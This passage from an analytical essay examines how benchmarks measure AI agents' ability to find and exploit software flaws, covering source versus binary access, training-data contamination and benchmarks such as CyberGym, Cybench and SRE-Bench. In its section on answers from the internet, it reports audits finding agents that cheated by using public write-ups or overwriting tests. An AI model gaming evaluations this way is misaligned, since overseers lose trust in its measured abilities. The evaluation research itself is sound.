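| Open-source programs | 80% | 60% |
| Proprietary programs | 70% | 30% |

KEX-bench compares the top-left cell of this table with the bottom-right cell, which on these numbers would give a gap of 50 points. The bottom row shows that only 40 of those points come from hiding the source of the proprietary programs. The other 10 arise because the agent does slightly worse on proprietary programs even when it can read their code.

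The top row shows a different loss, 20 points. Hiding the source might hurt an agent less when the program is open-source, because the model may have already seen the code or the program may use familiar libraries. In that case, a test like CyberBinGym would underestimate how much an attacker loses on FrameVault, even if the evaluator added runs with source. Detecting this requires the full experiment.

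Researchers have produced results for all four conditions, but with different tasks and agents. CyberGym belongs in the top left, CyberBinGym in the top right, Microsoft's tests of MDASH on Windows code in the bottom left, and SLYP and DeepBinary in the bottom right. Subtracting one of these scores from another would repeat the problem with KEX-bench. The Android benchmark by Zhang, Huang and colleagues tested the same programs with and without source, but all its apps are open source.

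Everything except the source has to stay the same within each row. The agent should get the same binary in both conditions, compiled with the same settings and defences. The model, agent, decompiler, debugger, starting information and call limit should match too. If the agent gets a sanitized copy for testing when it has the source, it should also get one when it doesn't. The proprietary program's owner would have to build that copy.

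The two rows are harder to match because their programs are different. An evaluator could pair flaws of the same type in programs of similar size, such as a missing length check in PhotoShelf with one in FrameVault, and require the same kind of exploit for both. The match would never be perfect, so each row would need many programs so that one unusually difficult product doesn't determine the result.

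The evaluator should also score each stage separately:

1. **Finding.** The agent starts with the program alone and has to identify the faulty function and explain the mistake.
2. **Triggering.** The evaluator tells the agent where the flaw is, and the agent has to produce an input that triggers it.
3. **Exploiting.** The evaluator supplies a working trigger, and the agent has to gain a specified kind of control.

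Giving the agent the answer to the previous stage keeps an early failure from hiding what it can do later. If the agent finds fewer flaws in binaries but exploits them equally well once it has a trigger, source code mainly helps with the search. If it does worse at triggering flaws, that would suggest it has trouble working out what input reaches the faulty code. SLYP's results suggest that finding flaws may suffer less than the other stages, at least when the agent knows what kind of flaw to look for, but only runs with source code could confirm that.

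Such an experiment would have to be much larger than most of the tests described here. With 20 tasks in each condition, the invented 20-point difference in the top row would have a margin of error of about 28 points, so it could easily be due to chance. With 100 tasks, the margin would be about 12 points. Even more data would be needed to check whether hiding the source lowers scores more on proprietary programs than on open ones, because that comparison combines the uncertainty of all four scores. Testing each program both ways would help somewhat, and repeated runs would reduce the effect of an agent's inconsistency.

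The main obstacle is testing an agent with the source code of a closed-source product, which requires the owner's help. Microsoft could run the whole experiment itself, and a smaller company could lend an evaluator the source of an old product under a confidentiality agreement.

Apple's software would allow a partial version of this experiment without access to private code. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* notes that the core of Apple's XNU kernel is open source, while many of its drivers are closed. An evaluator could test agents on the core with and without its source, then on the closed drivers without source, all on the same operating system with the same debugger. That would cover three of the four conditions and remove many of the differences that complicate the Linux and Windows results. It would not show how much the source would help on the drivers, which may contain different kinds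 of flaws from the core.

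## Whether training data inflates scores on open-source targets

Suppose an agent finds the missing length check in an old version of PhotoShelf, the fictional open-source picture program, within two minutes. The agent may be very good at finding flaws, or the developers' fix may have been in its model's training data. If the fix was in the training data, the score is a poor guide to how the agent would do on an unfamiliar program. Evaluators rebuild old flaws from a project's public history, but that history also contains the fixes, and AI companies collect training data from the same public sources.

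### What a model may already know

| Knowledge | Open-source program | Proprietary program |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Public, often in many copies | Rarely available, apart from leaks and open-source components |
| Fix and advisory (the notice that announces a flaw) | Both public, and the fix shows the faulty lines | Advisory public but often brief; fix available only as a changed binary |
| Exploits and write-ups | Often public | Often public for well-known products |
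| Answers on the internet during the test | All of the above | Mostly advisories and write-ups |

Proprietary targets reduce contamination but don't eliminate it. *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026), a paper on evaluating agents that test systems by attacking them, warns that a model may benefit from closely related exploit material in its training data, as well as from a write-up of the target itself.

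Remembering a particular flaw inflates a model's score. A model that remembers the PhotoShelf fix can go straight to the caption function, but that memory won't help it find a flaw that nobody has published. A model that has only read a lot of PhotoShelf's code may know how its picture files are laid out and which functions handle captions. That knowledge is real skill because it would also help the model find new flaws in PhotoShelf, but it may be of little use on FrameVault, the fictional closed-source photo program.

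Familiarity with a program matters most when the agent has only its binary. Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* that an agent that recognises a program can skip much of the work of figuring out what it is for.

### Flaws from before and after the cutoff

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date its training data ends. If a model does much better on flaws published before that date than on later ones, it may have memorized the earlier ones.

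Fang and colleagues made this comparison for GPT-4, whose cutoff was 6 November 2023. It exploited 87% of all 15 flaws and 82% of the 11 published after the cutoff. The drop of five points understates the difference, since the 87% includes the 11 newer flaws. The proper comparison is with the four older ones:

| Published | Exploited | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cutoff | 4 of 4 | 100% | 40% to 100% |
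| After the cutoff | 9 of 11 | 82% | 48% to 98% |

The gap is now 18 points, but it comes from two failures. If those had fallen at random among the 15 flaws, the chance that both would be on newer ones is 11/15 × 10/14, or 52%. For the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, GPT-4 would have had to fail on at least eight of the 11 newer flaws; even a success rate of 36% on those, against 100% on the older ones, would not have been enough.

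Both failures also have other likely explanations. The agent had trouble navigating one application, Iris, and the detailed description of the other flaw was in Chinese, while the agent's instructions were in English. The agent could also search the web, so it might have found material published after its cutoff. In a separate test without descriptions, Fang and colleagues report that GPT-4 identified 55.6% of the newer flaws but only a third of all 15. If it were relying on memory, it should have done worse on the newer ones. But there were 11 newer flaws, and no whole number out of 11 comes to 55.6%, so that figure is wrong.

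CyberGym allows a larger comparison. Wang, Shi and colleagues tested the four models for which more than 50 of the benchmark's flaws came after the training cutoff. The margins in the last column are approximate and based on the published counts.

| Model | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.9% of 1,419 | 12.5% of 88 | −0.6 ± 7 |
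| GPT-4.1 | 9.7% of 1,365 | 5.6% of 142 | +4.1 ± 4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 7.7% of 1,394 | 8.0% of 113 | −0.2 ± 5 |
| o4-mini | 2.4% of 1,365 | 2.8% of 142 | −0.4 ± 3 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and three of the four models did slightly better on the newer flaws, so a very large effect from training data is unlikely. But half of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score could have come from memory without the test detecting it, and GPT-4.1's success rate was over 40% lower on newer flaws. Without descriptions of the flaws, GPT-4.1 still triggered five of the 142 newer ones (3.5%), the same rate as on the whole benchmark.

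Wang, Shi and colleagues also argue that the models' low scores suggest they weren't reciting answers. That argument was reasonable in 2025 but is weaker now that the best models score above 80%. The newest flaws in CyberGym date from April 2025, before the likely cutoffs of most of today's models, so evaluators can't repeat the comparison for the models whose scores matter most.

Smaller benchmarks often have too few recent vulnerabilities to compare success rates before and after a model's training cutoff. In KEX-bench, a set of Linux and Windows kernel tasks, only three CVEs came out after the cutoff of any model tested. Jang and colleagues decided not to report separate success rates, because the same three flaws would be counted repeatedly and might differ from the others in difficulty or operating system. Kim and colleagues' comparison for Windows, which uses a separate date for each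 fix, also does not rule out a sizeable effect from training data. Wijayadi and colleagues saw no apparent memorisation in CyberBinGym.

Dates are also an imperfect guide to what a model has seen. PhotoShelf's developers might publish a fix weeks before the CVE appears, so a model could have read the fix even though its cutoff precedes the CVE. Newer flaws may also be harder to find if people have already found the easy ones, and lower scores on them would then look like an effect of memory. PhotoShelf's code was public long before the cutoff, so comparing older and newer flaws doesn't remove the effect of familiarity with the code.

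### Answers on the internet

An agent that hasn't memorised a solution may be able to look it up. *CTFusion* (2026), a benchmark of capture-the-flag challenges, treats this as cheating and distinguishes it from contamination, which happens in training.

Agents appear to look up answers only rarely in Cybench, where several evaluators have checked for it. NIST found that agents succeeded by using answers from the internet in at least 0.3% of its Cybench runs, and identified three such cases for GPT-5 and one for o3. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) cites a later audit by Stein, Brown and colleagues, in which 16 of 464 successful Cybench runs (3.4%) relied on public write-ups or on overwriting the tests. These audits count only successful cheating that was detected. The UK AI Security Institute also lists online searches among the common shortcuts in its cyber tests, according to The Decoder's *Every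 frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

Cutting the agent off from the internet stops it from looking up answers, but it can still recall them from training. *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (2026) acknowledges this limit in its method, which measures how much an agent gains from information introduced during a run. Isolation also makes the test less realistic, since attackers can search the web. *CTFusion* notes that human contestants also search the web, and usually start by looking for similar flaws and techniques.

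### Changing the names and the code

Another way to test for memorisation is to change a target's appearance while keeping the problem the same. A model that has memorised the answer may then fail to recognise the target, while one that works through the problem should still succeed.

In *Reveree*, Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026) used 88 reverse-engineering challenges, in which the agent must work out what a program does to find a flag. They first gave each model only a challenge's description and asked for the flag. A complete, correct answer almost certainly comes from memory, because the model has no program to analyse. Claude Opus 4.7 reproduced 7.4% of the flags from picoCTF, a public set of mostly easy challenges. Its answers shared at least four consecutive characters with 25.9% of the flags, though some of those matches may be guesses, since flags often contain readable words.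 No model produced a complete flag from NYU-CTF, a harder set.

The researchers then renamed the challenges or reworded their descriptions, and reran the ones each model had already solved:

| Model | Loss on picoCTF, in points | Loss on NYU-CTF when renamed | Loss on NYU-CTF when reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | At most 5 | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| OpenAI's Codex model | At most 5 | 18.8 | 12.5 |
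| GPT-5 | At most 5 | 30.0 | 25.0 |

The losses probably overstate the role of memory. The researchers reran only the challenges each model had solved, so every model started at 100% and its score could only stay the same or fall. An agent that solves a challenge four times out of five would lose 20 points on average in a rerun, even if the challenges were unchanged. The study did not rerun unchanged challenges to measure this effect. If memory explained the losses, we would also expect larger losses on picoCTF, since the models recalled flags from it, but they lost more on NYU-CTF.

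In *Reveree*, the programs themselves stayed the same. Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026), in *Capture the Flags*, rewrote the source code of 16 Python challenges without changing what it does. They tested 13 model configurations on each version, five times each:

| Version | Solved |
|---|---|
| Original | 98.0% |
| Variables, functions and classes renamed | 97.3% |
| Redundant loops, conditions, functions and comments added together | 64.0% |
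| Both renamed and added to | 55.7% |
| Processed with a tool that encrypts text and compresses the code | 28.4% |

Renaming alone made almost no difference, so the agents weren't relying on familiar names. The losses from the other changes could reflect memorisation, but the rewritten programs were also harder to read. The agents used nearly twice as many tools on the version with all the additions as on the original. Across the experiment, 97.9% of failures occurred because the agent ran out of its 200,000 tokens, and 1.1% because it submitted too many wrong flags. An agent that had never seen the original would probably have struggled with the longer version too.

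These challenges were also unusually easy. Honarvar and colleagues deliberately chose ones that models could already solve, and for three of them, running the supplied program was nearly enough to get the flag. The renaming result may not hold for a program with hundreds of thousands of lines of code, where a familiar function name could save an agent hours of searching.

### New flaws in familiar code

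An evaluator can more directly prevent an agent from recalling the answer by adding a new flaw. *CWE-bench*, from the company Collinear AI, does this in real open-source projects. Its 250 tasks cover eight programming languages and 185 entries in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of types of flaw. Each task starts with a project that once had a published CVE, but tests the agent on newly inserted flaws.

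The agent gets the code and a description of what an attacker might be able to do. It isn't told the type of flaw, its location or how many places need repair. It has an hour to audit the project and fix what it finds, and its container can connect only to the model. A program then checks that a set of exploits no longer works and that the project's normal functions still work. An agent that copies the developers' old fix fails, because that fix repairs a different flaw. AI judges and human reviewers helped refine these checks, but they don't decide the scores.

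The company has published 100 tasks, with their solutions and the records of 4,400 attempts, and keeps the other 150 private. The table shows average success over four attempts for the four leading agents and for the two with the largest gaps in success between the public and private tasks.

| Model | All 250 tasks | 100 public | 150 private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.1% | 67.2% | 67.0% |
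| Muse Wonder | 66.1% | 64.8% | 67.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 65.0% | 67.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.2% | 63.8% | 64.5% |
| Hy4 Preview | 47.3% | 52.0% | 44.2% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 45.3% | 41.5% | 47.8% |

Across the 11 models, scores on the public and private tasks differ by 2.7 points on average. Six models did better on the public tasks and five on the private ones, so the average public score is only 0.7 points higher. With this many tasks, a gap of up to about ten points for a single model could be due to chance.

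For now, the similar scores show mainly that the two sets of tasks are about equally hard. They aren't yet evidence that publishing tasks is harmless, because the company released the public tasks around the time of the tests, so the models had probably not trained on them. If later models do much better only on the public tasks, contamination would be the likely reason.

Keeping some tasks private doesn't make the code unfamiliar to a model, because the surrounding code is public in both sets. If an evaluator inserts a flaw by deleting PhotoShelf's length check, a model that remembers the original function might notice the missing line and put it back. Both the public and private scores would then overstate how well the model handles unfamiliar code, and comparing them wouldn't reveal the inflation.

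CWE-bench also measures repair rather than attack. An agent fails the task if it finds a flaw but breaks the program while fixing it, or if its model refuses to take part. The scores therefore don't show how many of the inserted flaws an agent could have exploited.

### Programs that no model has seen

A benchmark must use a program that has never been public to remove familiarity as well as memory. Spence and colleagues spent more than 5,000 hours of expert work on SRE-Bench, which contains 19 such programs and the systems that test them. That is over 260 hours per program, compared with the 5 to 24 hours that Zhu and colleagues needed to set up each existing web application for CVE-Bench.

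The programs average almost 17,000 lines of code, and none derives from a public project. They fall into five groups, and the agent always has to work out how a binary behaves:

- For a program that uses a private network protocol, the agent writes software that can communicate with its server.
- For a game, it triggers six hidden behaviours that the manual doesn't mention.
- For a file compressor, it writes a decoder that restores the original files exactly.
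- For harmless imitation malware, it writes a tool that removes the effects without damaging the user's data.
- For the firmware of an invented device, it gradually gains control through the device's interface.

The researchers compiled the programs in different ways, with and without symbols, and added protections against analysis to some copies. This produced 262 binaries with six tasks each, or 1,572 tasks. While building the benchmark, the researchers also had AI agents look for shortcuts. One agent found the name of a hidden game behaviour as readable text in the binary, so the researchers removed it and added a check for similar leaks.

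In the public test, every model ran in the same simple agent with its normal safeguards on, for up to six hours per binary:

| Model | Gradable runs (of 262) | Average tasks solved (of 6) | All six solved | Cost per binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 181 | 5.55 | 149 (82.3%) | $13.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 254 | 3.69 | 80 (31.5%) | $42.50 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 223 | 2.58 | 60 (26.9%) | $34.70 |
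| Claude Opus 5 | 256 | 1.91 | 32 (12.5%) | $23.60 |
| GPT-5.5 | 262 | 1.02 | 10 (3.8%) | $17.80 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 262 | 0.85 | 2 (0.8%) | $0.50 |
| Grok 4.5 | 218 | 0.45 | 2 (0.9%) | $13.50 |
| GLM 5.2 | 262 | 0.21 | 0 | $26.60 |

The percentages exclude runs that ended in a refusal or exceeded the model's context window, the amount of text it can handle at once. GPT-6 Astra refused often, and counting its excluded runs as failures would lower its rate of complete solutions from 82% to 57%, which is still the highest.

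OpenAI's and Anthropic's strongest models did better in an internal test without safeguards or spending limits. GPT-6 Astra solved all six tasks for a binary in 88.0% of attempts, and did so at least once in four attempts for 99.2% of the binaries. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 82.1% and 98.1%. A user without the private grader would have to work out which attempt was correct. But these results are good evidence that the best models can reverse-engineer substantial programs they have never seen, so this skill doesn't depend on remembering the target.

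Most other models did poorly, and Spence and colleagues conclude that skill with source code doesn't necessarily carry over to binaries. It's unclear from the scores how much of the difficulty comes from unfamiliar programs, because SRE-Bench also withholds the source code and adds protections. On one type of build, Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 5.33 of the six tasks without protections and 0.32 with them. Removing symbols lowered the four weakest models' scores by 50% to 71% but didn't lower GPT-6 Astra's.

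The researchers tried to isolate familiarity by setting the same task for three unprotected compressors, each compiled in eight ways:

| Compressor | GPT-5.6 Sol: fully solved, cost | GPT-5.5: fully solved, cost |
|---|---|---|
| Small private program, about 1,100 lines | 8 of 8, $0.90 | 8 of 8, $1.60 |
| Public gzip program with about 200 lines changed | 8 of 8, $2.19 | 8 of 8, $2.78 |
| Large private program | 7 of 8, $31.45 | 3 of 8, $24.37 |

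They say the gzip version was easy because the models' training data included its public code. This explanation is plausible and fits the low cost. However, the large private compressor combines several compression methods with encryption and error correction, so it would probably be harder than gzip even for a model that had seen neither. A better test would compare a public and a private program of similar size and design. The small private program also shows that an unfamiliar target can be easy.

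Spence and colleagues don't release SRE-Bench's binaries, so other laboratories have to submit their models for testing and can't check the grading themselves. The team includes employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and two of those companies make the highest-scoring models. Keeping the binaries unseen also depends on the model providers, because an agent that uses a hosted model sends parts of them to the provider's servers. SRE-Bench doesn't ask agents to find or exploit vulnerabilities, so a high score shows that an agent can understand an unfamiliar binary, which is only part of attacking one.

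### Attackers' models have read the code too

Defenders of open-source targets can reply that scores should include any advantage a model gains from training on the target's code. A criminal who attacks PhotoShelf may use the same model as the evaluator. If training on PhotoShelf's code makes that model better at finding new flaws in that code, a test that removes the advantage would underestimate the danger to PhotoShelf's users.

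Memorizing a particular flaw can be part of the threat a model poses. An attacker whose model has memorized a repaired flaw in PhotoShelf can break into websites that still run the old version without having to find a new flaw. Memorization makes a score misleading only when a reader takes the score as evidence that the agent can find unpublished flaws.

The reply is convincing for open-source software, but it doesn't extend to FrameVault. An attacker's model has probably never seen FrameVault's source, so it would lack whatever advantage familiarity gives it on PhotoShelf. The size of that advantage is unknown. An evaluator could estimate it by planting the same kinds of flaw in well-known projects and in private programs of similar size, then giving the agent the source of both and comparing its scores. CWE-bench already has planted flaws and SRE-Bench has private programs, but neither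 benchmark has both.
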